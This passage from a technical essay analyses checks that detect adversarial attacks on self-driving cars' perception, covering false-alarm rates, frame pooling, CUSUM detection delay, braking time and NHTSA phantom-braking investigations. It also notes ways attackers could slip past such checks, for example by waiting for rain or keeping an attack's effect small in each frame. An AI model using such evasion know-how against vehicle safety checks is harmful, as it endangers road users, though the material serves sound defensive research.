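Suppose that a car meets 20 new tracks a minute and that its check has an FPR of 5% per track. It then raises one false alarm a minute on average. Suppose also that an attacker is behind a share a of all tracks, with a equal to one in a million, and that the check catches 99% of attacks. The share of alarms that are real is

(a × TPR) / (a × TPR + (1 − a) × FPR),

which comes to 0.00000099 / 0.050001, or about one alarm in 50,000. Catching every attack would not noticeably change this, because false alarms make up almost the whole of the denominator. Only a lower FPR helps:

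| FPR per track | Average time between false alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 minute | 1 in 50,000 |
| 1% | 5 minutes | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 50 minutes | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.001% | 83 hours | 1 in 11 |
| 0.000083% | 1,000 hours | Just over half |

The last row gives the false positive rate (FPR) that produces one false alarm per 1,000 hours of driving. The car encounters 1.2 million tracks in that time, so the check can wrongly flag only about 8 in every 10 million, which is 60,000 times lower than 5%.

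Of the two assumptions, 20 tracks a minute looks reasonable. The steadiest lidar tracker in the table above correctly followed about 14 objects at each labelled moment. If each stayed in range for 20 seconds, the car would encounter about 42 new ones a minute. The number would be far lower on an empty motorway, or if the check used only the forward-facing camera. Broken tracks add to the number, since each restarted track has to be checked again.

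One attack per million tracks is probably much too high a rate for an ordinary car. It means an attack about every 830 hours, or roughly every two years for someone who drives an hour a day. If the true rate were one in a billion, only about one in 840 alarms would be real, even with the check in the last row.

It would also take a long time to show that a check is this good. To be 95% confident that it averages no more than one false alarm per 1,000 hours, a carmaker would need to drive about 3,000 hours without one. The nuScenes validation set lasts 50 minutes, and the PhySense road test lasted 8.6 hours.

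### Rates in different units

Published false positive rates look easier to compare than they are. Man and colleagues report 5% per track for PercepGuard, Cho's group 4.5% per lidar sweep for ADoPT, and Han's group 3.3% per run for a clean sign on the right-hand side of the road. The three numbers are close together, but an hour of driving contains very different numbers of tracks, sweeps and runs:

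| Check | FPR | Assumed number of cases | Flagged cases per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| PercepGuard | 5% per track | 20 tracks a minute | 60 |
| ADoPT | 4.5% per sweep | 10 sweeps a second | 1,620 |
| Han and colleagues | 3.3% per run | 30 signs an hour | 1 |

The third check isn't necessarily 1,600 times better than the second. Flagged sweeps probably come in bursts, and if each burst lasted one second, 1,620 flagged sweeps would be 162 separate alarms. The 3.3%, on the other hand, may lead to an undercount because it covers only approaches to a sign. The check by Han and colleagues runs all the time, so an emergency stop or a bumpy road between signs could cause alarms that the trial could not record.

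Each rate also depends on the footage. PercepGuard's ranged from 5% to 23.6% in the tests described earlier. Test sets usually consist of short clips chosen because they show a trackable object, which leaves out much of what a car sees in an hour. A more useful figure, which none of the three papers gives, would be the number of separate alarms per hour over long, unselected recordings, with a stated rule for when two flagged frames belong to the same alarm.

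### Ways to cut false alarms

The simplest measure is to set separate thresholds for clear weather, rain, night and so on. In the tracker example from the last section, a threshold of 8 centimetres with ordinary errors of 2 centimetres gives a false alarm every nine minutes. If rain doubled the errors to 4 centimetres, the same threshold would give one every 0.7 seconds. Doubling the threshold to 16 centimetres would restore the nine-minute interval, but it would also let an attacker shift a car's box by 8.9 metres in one second without an alarm, up from 4.4 metres.

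An attacker who knows this can wait for rain. The car also has to recognise the weather correctly, and the carmaker needs enough attack-free recordings in each condition to set the threshold. If it rains during 5% of driving, recording 3,000 hours of driving in rain takes 60,000 hours on the road.

A check could instead divide each residual by the predictor's uncertainty, as AWARE's monitor does, but this works only if that uncertainty is accurate. Osterburg and colleagues compared Kalman filters' calculated uncertainty with their actual errors and found standard trackers severely overconfident. They measured the average squared error in units of the filter's uncertainty, taken over nine quantities such as position and size. A well-calibrated filter should score about nine at most. Their best version scored 20.4. Poly-MOT scored about 600 trillion, so its calculated uncertainty for at least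 some quantity must be close to zero.

Even slight overconfidence in the filter causes many more false alarms. If real errors are one and a half times as large as the filter estimates, a limit of three standard deviations is really a limit of two, and the check flags nearly 5% of ordinary measurements instead of 0.3%. Osterburg's group reduced the problem by estimating the noise for each class from data, because a pedestrian's position is harder to measure than a car's and pedestrians change direction more abruptly. This also cut identity switches from 235 with Poly-MOT to 190.

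Another way to reduce false alarms is a warning stage, such as the caution interval of Han's group. If a check wrongly flagged 1% of frames and the errors were independent, requiring three flagged frames in a row would reduce the rate to one in a million. But errors cluster. If a flagged frame had a 70% chance of being followed by another, the rate would be 0.01 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49%, about half the original rate. Waiting also delays the response. Uber's action suppression was in effect a warning stage, and it used up most of the time left before the crash.

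A second cue can help more if it fails at different times from the first. *Remote Perception Attacks against Camera-based Object Recognition Systems and Countermeasures* (2023) studied projectors that shine patterns into a camera's lens, producing flare and ghost images that a detector takes for objects. The defence looks for a ghost that overlaps a detected object. Ordinary lights also cause flare, so the defence uses consistency over space and time to remove false positives. The worst equal error rate in the experiments was 5%, meaning that the defence missed 5% of attacks and wrongly flagged 5% of attack-free cases when its threshold was set to make the two rates equal.

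A 5% FPR is still far too high for a car that runs the check all day. If two cues each had an equal error rate of 5% and their errors were independent, requiring both to flag an input would lower the FPR to 0.25%. Reaching 8 in 10 million would take five such cues. Each would miss 5% of attacks, so all five would flag only 77% of them.

Real cues are also not independent, because glare or heavy rain can disrupt several at once. Comparing the camera with lidar is the most obvious second cue, but the two also disagree in normal driving. Kang's group wrote a rule that flags disagreements between lidar and camera boxes on nuScenes, and 98% of the flags they examined were ordinary errors by one model or the other.

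Steadier perception reduces false alarms without changing the check. Kang's group fine-tuned their street-camera detector on 1,000 frames, 750 of which had broken the flicker rule, using corrections that the software generated from neighbouring frames. The detector's average precision rose from 34.4 to 49.9 without any hand labelling. For tracking, *PlugTrack* blends a Kalman filter's predictions with learned ones and reports 5% to 24% fewer identity switches. These gains fall well short of a factor of 60,000.

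### Phantom braking

The harm a false alarm causes depends on what the car does next. NHTSA's files on phantom braking, in which a car slows for no visible reason, give some idea of that harm, although none of the cases involves a check for attacks.

In February 2022 the regulator opened an investigation into 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from model years 2021 and 2022. Drivers reported that the car suddenly slowed while adaptive cruise control was on, often on fast roads in sunshine with shadows on the surface. It typically lost 10 to 20 mph in one to three seconds, a deceleration of between 1.5 m/s², which is ordinary braking, and nearly 9 m/s², which is an emergency stop.

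NHTSA (2026) closed the investigation on 29 June 2026 without requiring any action from Tesla. By then it had received 1,182 complaints and had about 25,900 reports in all, excluding duplicates, but had identified no collisions. Tesla had issued software updates in February and March 2022, and the number of incidents fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. The regulator cited a "low demonstrated hazard to drivers" but stated that closing the case is not a finding that no defect exists.

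Part of Tesla's data also matched the company's mid-2021 switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone. One would expect this if radar had been serving as a second cue, but NHTSA doesn't claim that the switch caused the braking.

In January 2025, NHTSA (2025) upgraded its investigation of automatic emergency braking in about 295,000 Honda Insight and Passport cars to an engineering analysis, a deeper stage of investigation. It had 475 reports of braking with nothing in the way, three of which alleged a crash. Honda said some customers might not have understood the system. Many owners said dealers could not reproduce the problem or had told them it was normal.

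The two files count reports differently, but the alleged crashes are in the one with far fewer reports. A difference in how hard the cars braked may explain this, since the Honda system is designed for emergency braking and the Tesla complaints concerned cruise control.

Compared with these files, a rate of one false alarm per 1,000 hours does not look strict. If each of the 695,000 Teslas had such a check and drove for an hour a day, the fleet would have about 695 false alarms a day, or 250,000 a year. That is roughly ten times the number of reports NHTSA collected in over four years, though many drivers never report an incident.

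An alarm from the check by Han and colleagues would also prompt a harsher response, because it can bring the car to a halt. The Teslas did not come to a complete stop, and drivers typically overrode the braking by pressing the accelerator, which nobody is there to do in a driverless car.

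## Detection delay and the time left to brake

Waiting for more frames is the easiest way to cut false alarms, but the car keeps moving in the meantime. At 25 metres per second (56 mph), it gets 2.5 metres closer to whatever an attack is hiding every tenth of a second. Detection delay, the time from the start of an attack's effect to the alarm, must be shorter than the time left before the car has to brake. Much of that delay comes from how a check combines its single-frame results.

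### Pooling verdicts over frames

In *Weighted Average Precision*, the software makes a copy of each frame with fewer brightness levels, runs the detector on both images, and measures how far the two sets of boxes differ. It raises an alarm only if the difference exceeds a threshold θ for three consecutive frames, because tracker hijacking takes about three fooled frames.

The paper gives the rule as a product of signs, sgn(D₁ − θ) × sgn(D₂ − θ) × sgn(D₃ − θ), where D is the difference for one frame and θ is the threshold. This product also equals 1 when two of the frames fall below the threshold, because the two minus signs cancel. This is probably a notation error.

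Pooling three frames raised the check's accuracy against the strongest attack tested, a faint digital perturbation, from 72.1% with single frames to 85.4%. Accuracy rose by about five points against random noise and a change of brightness. However, another table in the paper gives a single-frame accuracy of 83.8% under the same attack and settings, which would reduce the gain to less than two points. The paper reports only accuracy for the pooled check, not false positive or false negative rates, and its list of contributions still has a placeholder "x" for each of the two percentages.

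A majority vote is more forgiving. Kaur, Kantaros and colleagues (2023), in *Detection of Adversarial Physical Attacks in Time-Series Image Data*, used one in VG*, which has no connection with the check on vehicle motion by Han and colleagues. It works on a traffic sign as follows:

1. A classifier reads the sign and outputs a probability for each class.
2. The software changes the brightness of the image and runs the classifier again.
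3. If the two sets of probabilities differ by more than a threshold, it flags the frame, since stickers tend to lose their effect when the brightness changes.
4. It counts the flags over a sliding window of past frames and calls the sign adversarial if at least half the frames have one.

With one of the two classifiers in the study, the single-frame part flagged 80% of attacked images and 19% of clean ones in the set used for tuning. If errors were independent from frame to frame, different pooling rules would turn those rates into the following for 11 frames:

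| Rule | Attacked signs that raise an alarm | Clean signs that raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| At least one frame flagged | Nearly 100% | 90% |
| At least six frames flagged | 98.8% | 0.9% |
| All 11 frames flagged | 8.6% | 1 in 86 million |

Kaur and colleagues prove that the vote is right more often than the single-frame detector if that detector is right with probability p > 0.5, the frames are independent, and the number of frames L satisfies

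L > 2 × (ln 2 − ln(1 − p)) / (2p − 1)².

The formula gives about 80 frames for p = 0.6 and about 9 for p = 0.9. The paper's illustration gives half those values, 40.24 and 4.69. Either way, the condition requires far more frames than necessary. With p = 0.6, a vote over three independent frames is right 64.8% of the time.

Independence is the larger problem. The group filmed clean and stickered signs with a phone at 30 frames a second, and measured the share of frames that each method labelled correctly. They also put two other single-frame detectors into the same vote:

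| Detector and sign | One frame | Window of 30 frames | All frames so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| VG*, clean stop sign | 87.4% | 90.4% | 93.0% |
| VG*, clean yield sign | 92.6% | 100% | 100% |
| VG*, attacked yield sign | 86.3% | 90.2% | 83.3% |
| Distance from training data, attacked yield sign | 34.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Noise removal, attacked speed-limit sign | 34.0% | 26.6% | 11.2% |

For the clean stop sign, the theoretical error after 30 independent frames is at most about 0.05%, but the measured error was 9.6%. The mistakes evidently came in clusters or were concentrated in a few videos. The last row shows that when a detector is usually wrong, voting makes it wrong more consistently.

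The videos also left plenty of time for the vote. They lasted 12 seconds on average and started about 15 metres from the sign, so the camera moved at walking pace. A car at 25 mph would cover those 15 metres in 1.3 seconds, or 40 frames. With a 30-frame window, VG* needs at least 15 flagged frames to raise an alarm. Those 15 frames take half a second, during which the car travels 5.6 metres. If VG* instead votes over all frames so far, and an attacker switches on a projector after four seconds of clean video, the vote takes about four more seconds to change.

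When Man and colleagues pooled the verdicts of two single-frame defences, a threshold on the share of flagged frames worked better than one on the longest unbroken run of flagged frames, which gives some support for using votes rather than runs.

Clusters of false flags cause especially long delays for a rule that requires an unbroken run of flags. In the last section's example, a check wrongly flagged 1% of frames, and each false flag had a 70% chance of being followed by another. At 10 frames a second, limiting false alarms to one per 1,000 hours would then require 34 flags in a row, which takes 3.4 seconds.

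### Adding up the evidence

A vote counts a frame that barely exceeds the threshold as much as one that exceeds it by a wide margin. The cumulative sum method (CUSUM), which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, takes the size of each score into account. At every frame, it divides the likelihood of the score under attack by its likelihood in ordinary driving and adds the logarithm of that ratio to a running total. It resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative.

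Suppose a check's score is normally distributed, and an attack raises its average by one standard deviation. Measured in standard deviations above the ordinary average, a score of x then adds x − 0.5:

| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.3 | −0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| Amount added | −0.2 | −1.3 | 0.7 | 1.1 | −0.1 | 1.4 |
| Running sum | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 3.1 |

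In ordinary driving the sum falls by 0.5 per frame on average and stays near zero, while under attack it rises by 0.5 per frame. The running total in Han and colleagues' check can only grow, so a caution interval has to reset it.

Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that there is a limit to how fast any such rule can be. If false alarms are γ frames apart on average, then for large γ the average delay in the worst case is at least about

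ln(γ) / I frames,

where I is the average information per frame, the amount by which CUSUM's sum grows under attack. Its unit is the nat, the counterpart of the bit for natural logarithms. At 10 frames a second, one false alarm per 1,000 hours means γ = 36 million, and ln(γ) is 17.4. With 0.5 nats per frame, as in the example, the delay is about 35 frames, or 3.5 seconds. A stronger signal shortens it a great deal, and a stricter false alarm rate lengthens it only a little:

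| Average time between false alarms | Score rises by 1 standard deviation (0.5 nats) | By 2 (2 nats) | By 3 (4.5 nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1.3 s | 0.3 s | 0.1 s |
| 1 hour | 2.1 s | 0.5 s | 0.2 s |
| 1,000 hours | 3.5 s | 0.9 s | 0.4 s |
| 1 million hours | 4.9 s | 1.2 s | 0.5 s |

The result assumes independent frames and a known attack, so real delays will usually be longer. If frames came in nearly identical pairs, each pair would carry the information of one frame, and the 3.5 seconds would become about 6.7. With groups of five, it would become about 16 seconds. A faster camera therefore helps much less than the formula suggests, because frames taken closer together are more alike.

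Following several objects also adds to the delay. To keep the false alarm rate for the whole car at one per 1,000 hours while following 14 objects, the rate for each object must be 14 times lower, which adds about half a second at 0.5 nats per frame. An attack that stays consistent across frames delays detection far more. If it raises the score by a fifth of a standard deviation, each frame carries 0.02 nats, and the delay is about 87 seconds.

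### How long the car can wait

A car that sees a stationary obstacle D metres ahead, travels at v metres per second and brakes at a metres per second squared needs v²/(2a) metres to stop. If its software and brakes take r seconds to respond, the time left for deciding is

D/v − v/(2a) − r.

The first term is the time to collision. At 25 metres per second, with the object 80 metres away, braking at 6 m/s² and a response time of 0.5 seconds, this is 3.2 − 2.1 − 0.5, or about 0.6 seconds. At 10 metres per second (22 mph), it is 8 − 0.8 − 0.5, or about 6.7 seconds. Time runs out quickly as speed rises, and faster still on a wet road or when the object comes into view late:

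| Speed | 80 m away, braking at 6 m/s² | 80 m away, braking at 4 m/s² | 40 m away, braking at 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 6.7 s | 6.3 s | 2.7 s |
| 15 m/s | 3.6 s | 3.0 s | 0.9 s |
| 20 m/s | 1.8 s | 1.0 s | Too late |
| 25 m/s | 0.6 s | Too late | Too late |

In the example with 0.5 nats per frame, the check takes 3.5 seconds. If the object is 80 metres away, that would leave a car travelling at 10 metres per second enough time to brake, and a car at 15 metres per second just enough. To decide within 0.6 seconds while raising one false alarm per 1,000 hours, a check running at 10 frames a second would need almost 3 nats per frame, so the attack would have to raise the check's score by about 2.4 standard deviations in every frame.

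Detectors find signs late, which reduces the time left for a consistency check. In the 2023 stop-sign study by Wang and colleagues, the detector found the clean sign reliably only within about 30 metres, and at 35 mph the car needed about 20 metres to stop. A check would have had about 10 metres, or 0.6 seconds, to detect a problem.

If an attack makes a false obstacle appear 80 metres ahead of a car travelling at 25 metres per second, the check has the same 0.6 seconds to dismiss it before the car must brake in case it is real. For attacks on steering, the check must detect the attack before the car leaves its lane, which took about 0.9 seconds with the dirty-road patch.

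### Published delays

Papers measure delay from different starting points, and some figures cover only computing time:

| Check | Published figure | Distance covered at 25 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Visual odometry | 64 to 82 ms after a sudden change in the software's messages | 2 m |
| PercepGuard | Five frames, 0.17 s at 30 frames a second | 4 m |
| PercepGuard, at the frame rate of its data | Five frames, 1 s at 5 frames a second | 25 m |
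| Autoencoder with a sliding window (Cai and Koutsoukos) | 0.6 to 1 s | 15 to 25 m |
| ADoPT | 2.1 s of computing for one check | 53 m |
| Vehicle motion, from warning to alarm | 0.5 to 3 s | 13 to 75 m |

Man and colleagues give the 0.17 seconds as an illustration. Their driving videos had five frames a second, so the network learned how far a box moves in a fifth of a second. At 30 frames a second, boxes would move about a sixth as far between frames, so the tracks would be unlike any in the network's training data. A carmaker could retrain it on faster video, but boxes move much less in a sixth of a second than in a whole second, and nobody has shown that the accuracy would hold. Using every sixth frame would avoid the problem but bring the delay back to one second, which is longer than the 0.6 seconds available at 25 metres per second.

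Han and colleagues state that PercepGuard needs 128 to 160 milliseconds, which is its computing time of 32 milliseconds per frame multiplied by four or five frames. This leaves out the time the frames take to arrive, which is half a second for five frames in their simulator, running at 10 frames a second. Their comparison also lists PercepGuard's detection latency as 6.73 seconds, about 40 times the 160-millisecond figure.

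That comparison seems to count from the start of the run. It lists detection times for the group's own check of 6.54 seconds against SLAP, the projector attack, and 5.03 seconds against ShapeShifter, in runs lasting 10 seconds. Elsewhere, the paper reports alarms at frame 65 for SLAP and frame 50 for a version of ShapeShifter, or 6.5 and 5 seconds at 10 frames a second. If the comparison does count from the start, both of its figures include the part of the run before the attack had any effect.

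The frame numbers allow a better estimate of the delay. For SLAP, the warning came at frame 35 and the alarm at frame 65, three seconds later. In five of the seven rows of results, the alarm followed the warning by 2.5 to 3 seconds. The shortest gap was half a second, for the camouflaged sign. These are minimum delays, because the warning comes only after the attack has disturbed the car's motion. At 10 metres per second, a delay of three seconds leaves enough time to brake for an object 80 metres away, but not for one 40 metres away.

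The road test, which began 10 metres from the sign at 5 metres per second, shows how little time is left to brake even at low speed. At the camera's 30 frames a second, the warning came at frame 35 and the alarm at frame 40, 1.33 seconds after the start. If the vehicle held its speed, it had covered 6.7 metres by then and had 3.3 metres left. Braking at 6 m/s² takes 2.1 metres, so it could stop in time only if the brakes responded within a quarter of a second. The gradual stop that Han's group propose would take longer. At 2 m/s², the vehicle would need 6.3 metres and would pass the sign.

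### What the car should do on an alarm

Braking hard on every alarm protects against a hidden obstacle, but it makes each false alarm dangerous to the traffic behind. A car could instead slow gently at the first suspicious frame and brake hard only if later frames support the suspicion. At 25 metres per second with the object 80 metres away, gentle braking at 2 m/s² would extend the decision time from 0.6 seconds to nearly 1 second. If the suspicion proved false, the car would have lost about 2 metres per second (4 mph). The gain is modest, and passengers would often feel these small slowdowns because suspicious frames are more frequent than alarms.

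Alternatively, the car could keep driving on information still considered reliable. *Weighted Average Precision* suggests going back to the Kalman filter's predictions. This suits a tracked vehicle that a patch briefly hides, but the predictions soon go out of date. If the vehicle ahead starts to brake at 6 m/s², a forecast that assumes constant speed is wrong by 3 metres after one second and by 12 after two. The attack may also have already corrupted the filter. In the worked example of tracker hijacking, two false boxes were enough to give a parked car an estimated sideways speed of 6 m/s, and a check that waits for three suspicious frames would fall back on that false speed. To avoid this, the software would have to restore a filter state saved before the first suspicious frame.

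Lidar or radar can take over obstacle detection from the camera, and a map can supply the positions of signs. A second sensor is also the quickest check, since a lidar scanning ten times a second can show within a tenth of a second whether something solid is ahead. It cannot detect a changed speed limit or show whether the solid object is a person.

Man and colleagues advise sending the alarm to the planner as a warning about the object, rather than as an instruction to ignore it, because unusual but genuine cases also trigger false alarms. This seems the safest way to use a class check. If the detector reports a person but the track looks like a car's, the planner can allow for both and keep enough distance for something that might stop suddenly or move off at 30 mph.

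Handing control to a driver works only if the driver has enough time to react and brake. Sato and colleagues used an average reaction time of 2.5 seconds in the dirty-road study. At that reaction time, a car travelling at 25 metres per second covers about 63 metres before the driver brakes and another 52 while stopping, 115 metres in total, so an alarm about an object 80 metres away would come too late. At 10 metres per second the car needs 33 metres, so the check has 4.7 seconds to raise an alarm about the same object. A driverless car has nobody to hand over to, and an operator may not be watching, as in Tempe.

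Nobody seems to have published a closed-loop test, in which the alarm changes how the car drives, that counts the collisions a temporal check prevents. Han's group came closest. Their simulated cars reacted to the attacks and their design includes a safe stop, but they report detection rates, not how many attacked cars stopped in time. Man and colleagues had people drive both vehicles and analysed the recordings afterwards. Kaur and colleagues used phone videos, and the tests in *Weighted Average Precision* inserted attacked frames into existing footage.

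The simulations by Wang and colleagues would be a natural starting point because they show how often an attacked car runs a stop sign at each speed. Repeating the same drives with a consistency check switched on would show how many violations it prevents. Running the check on drives without attacks would show how often it stops the car unnecessarily, and whether those stops cause collisions with cars following behind.
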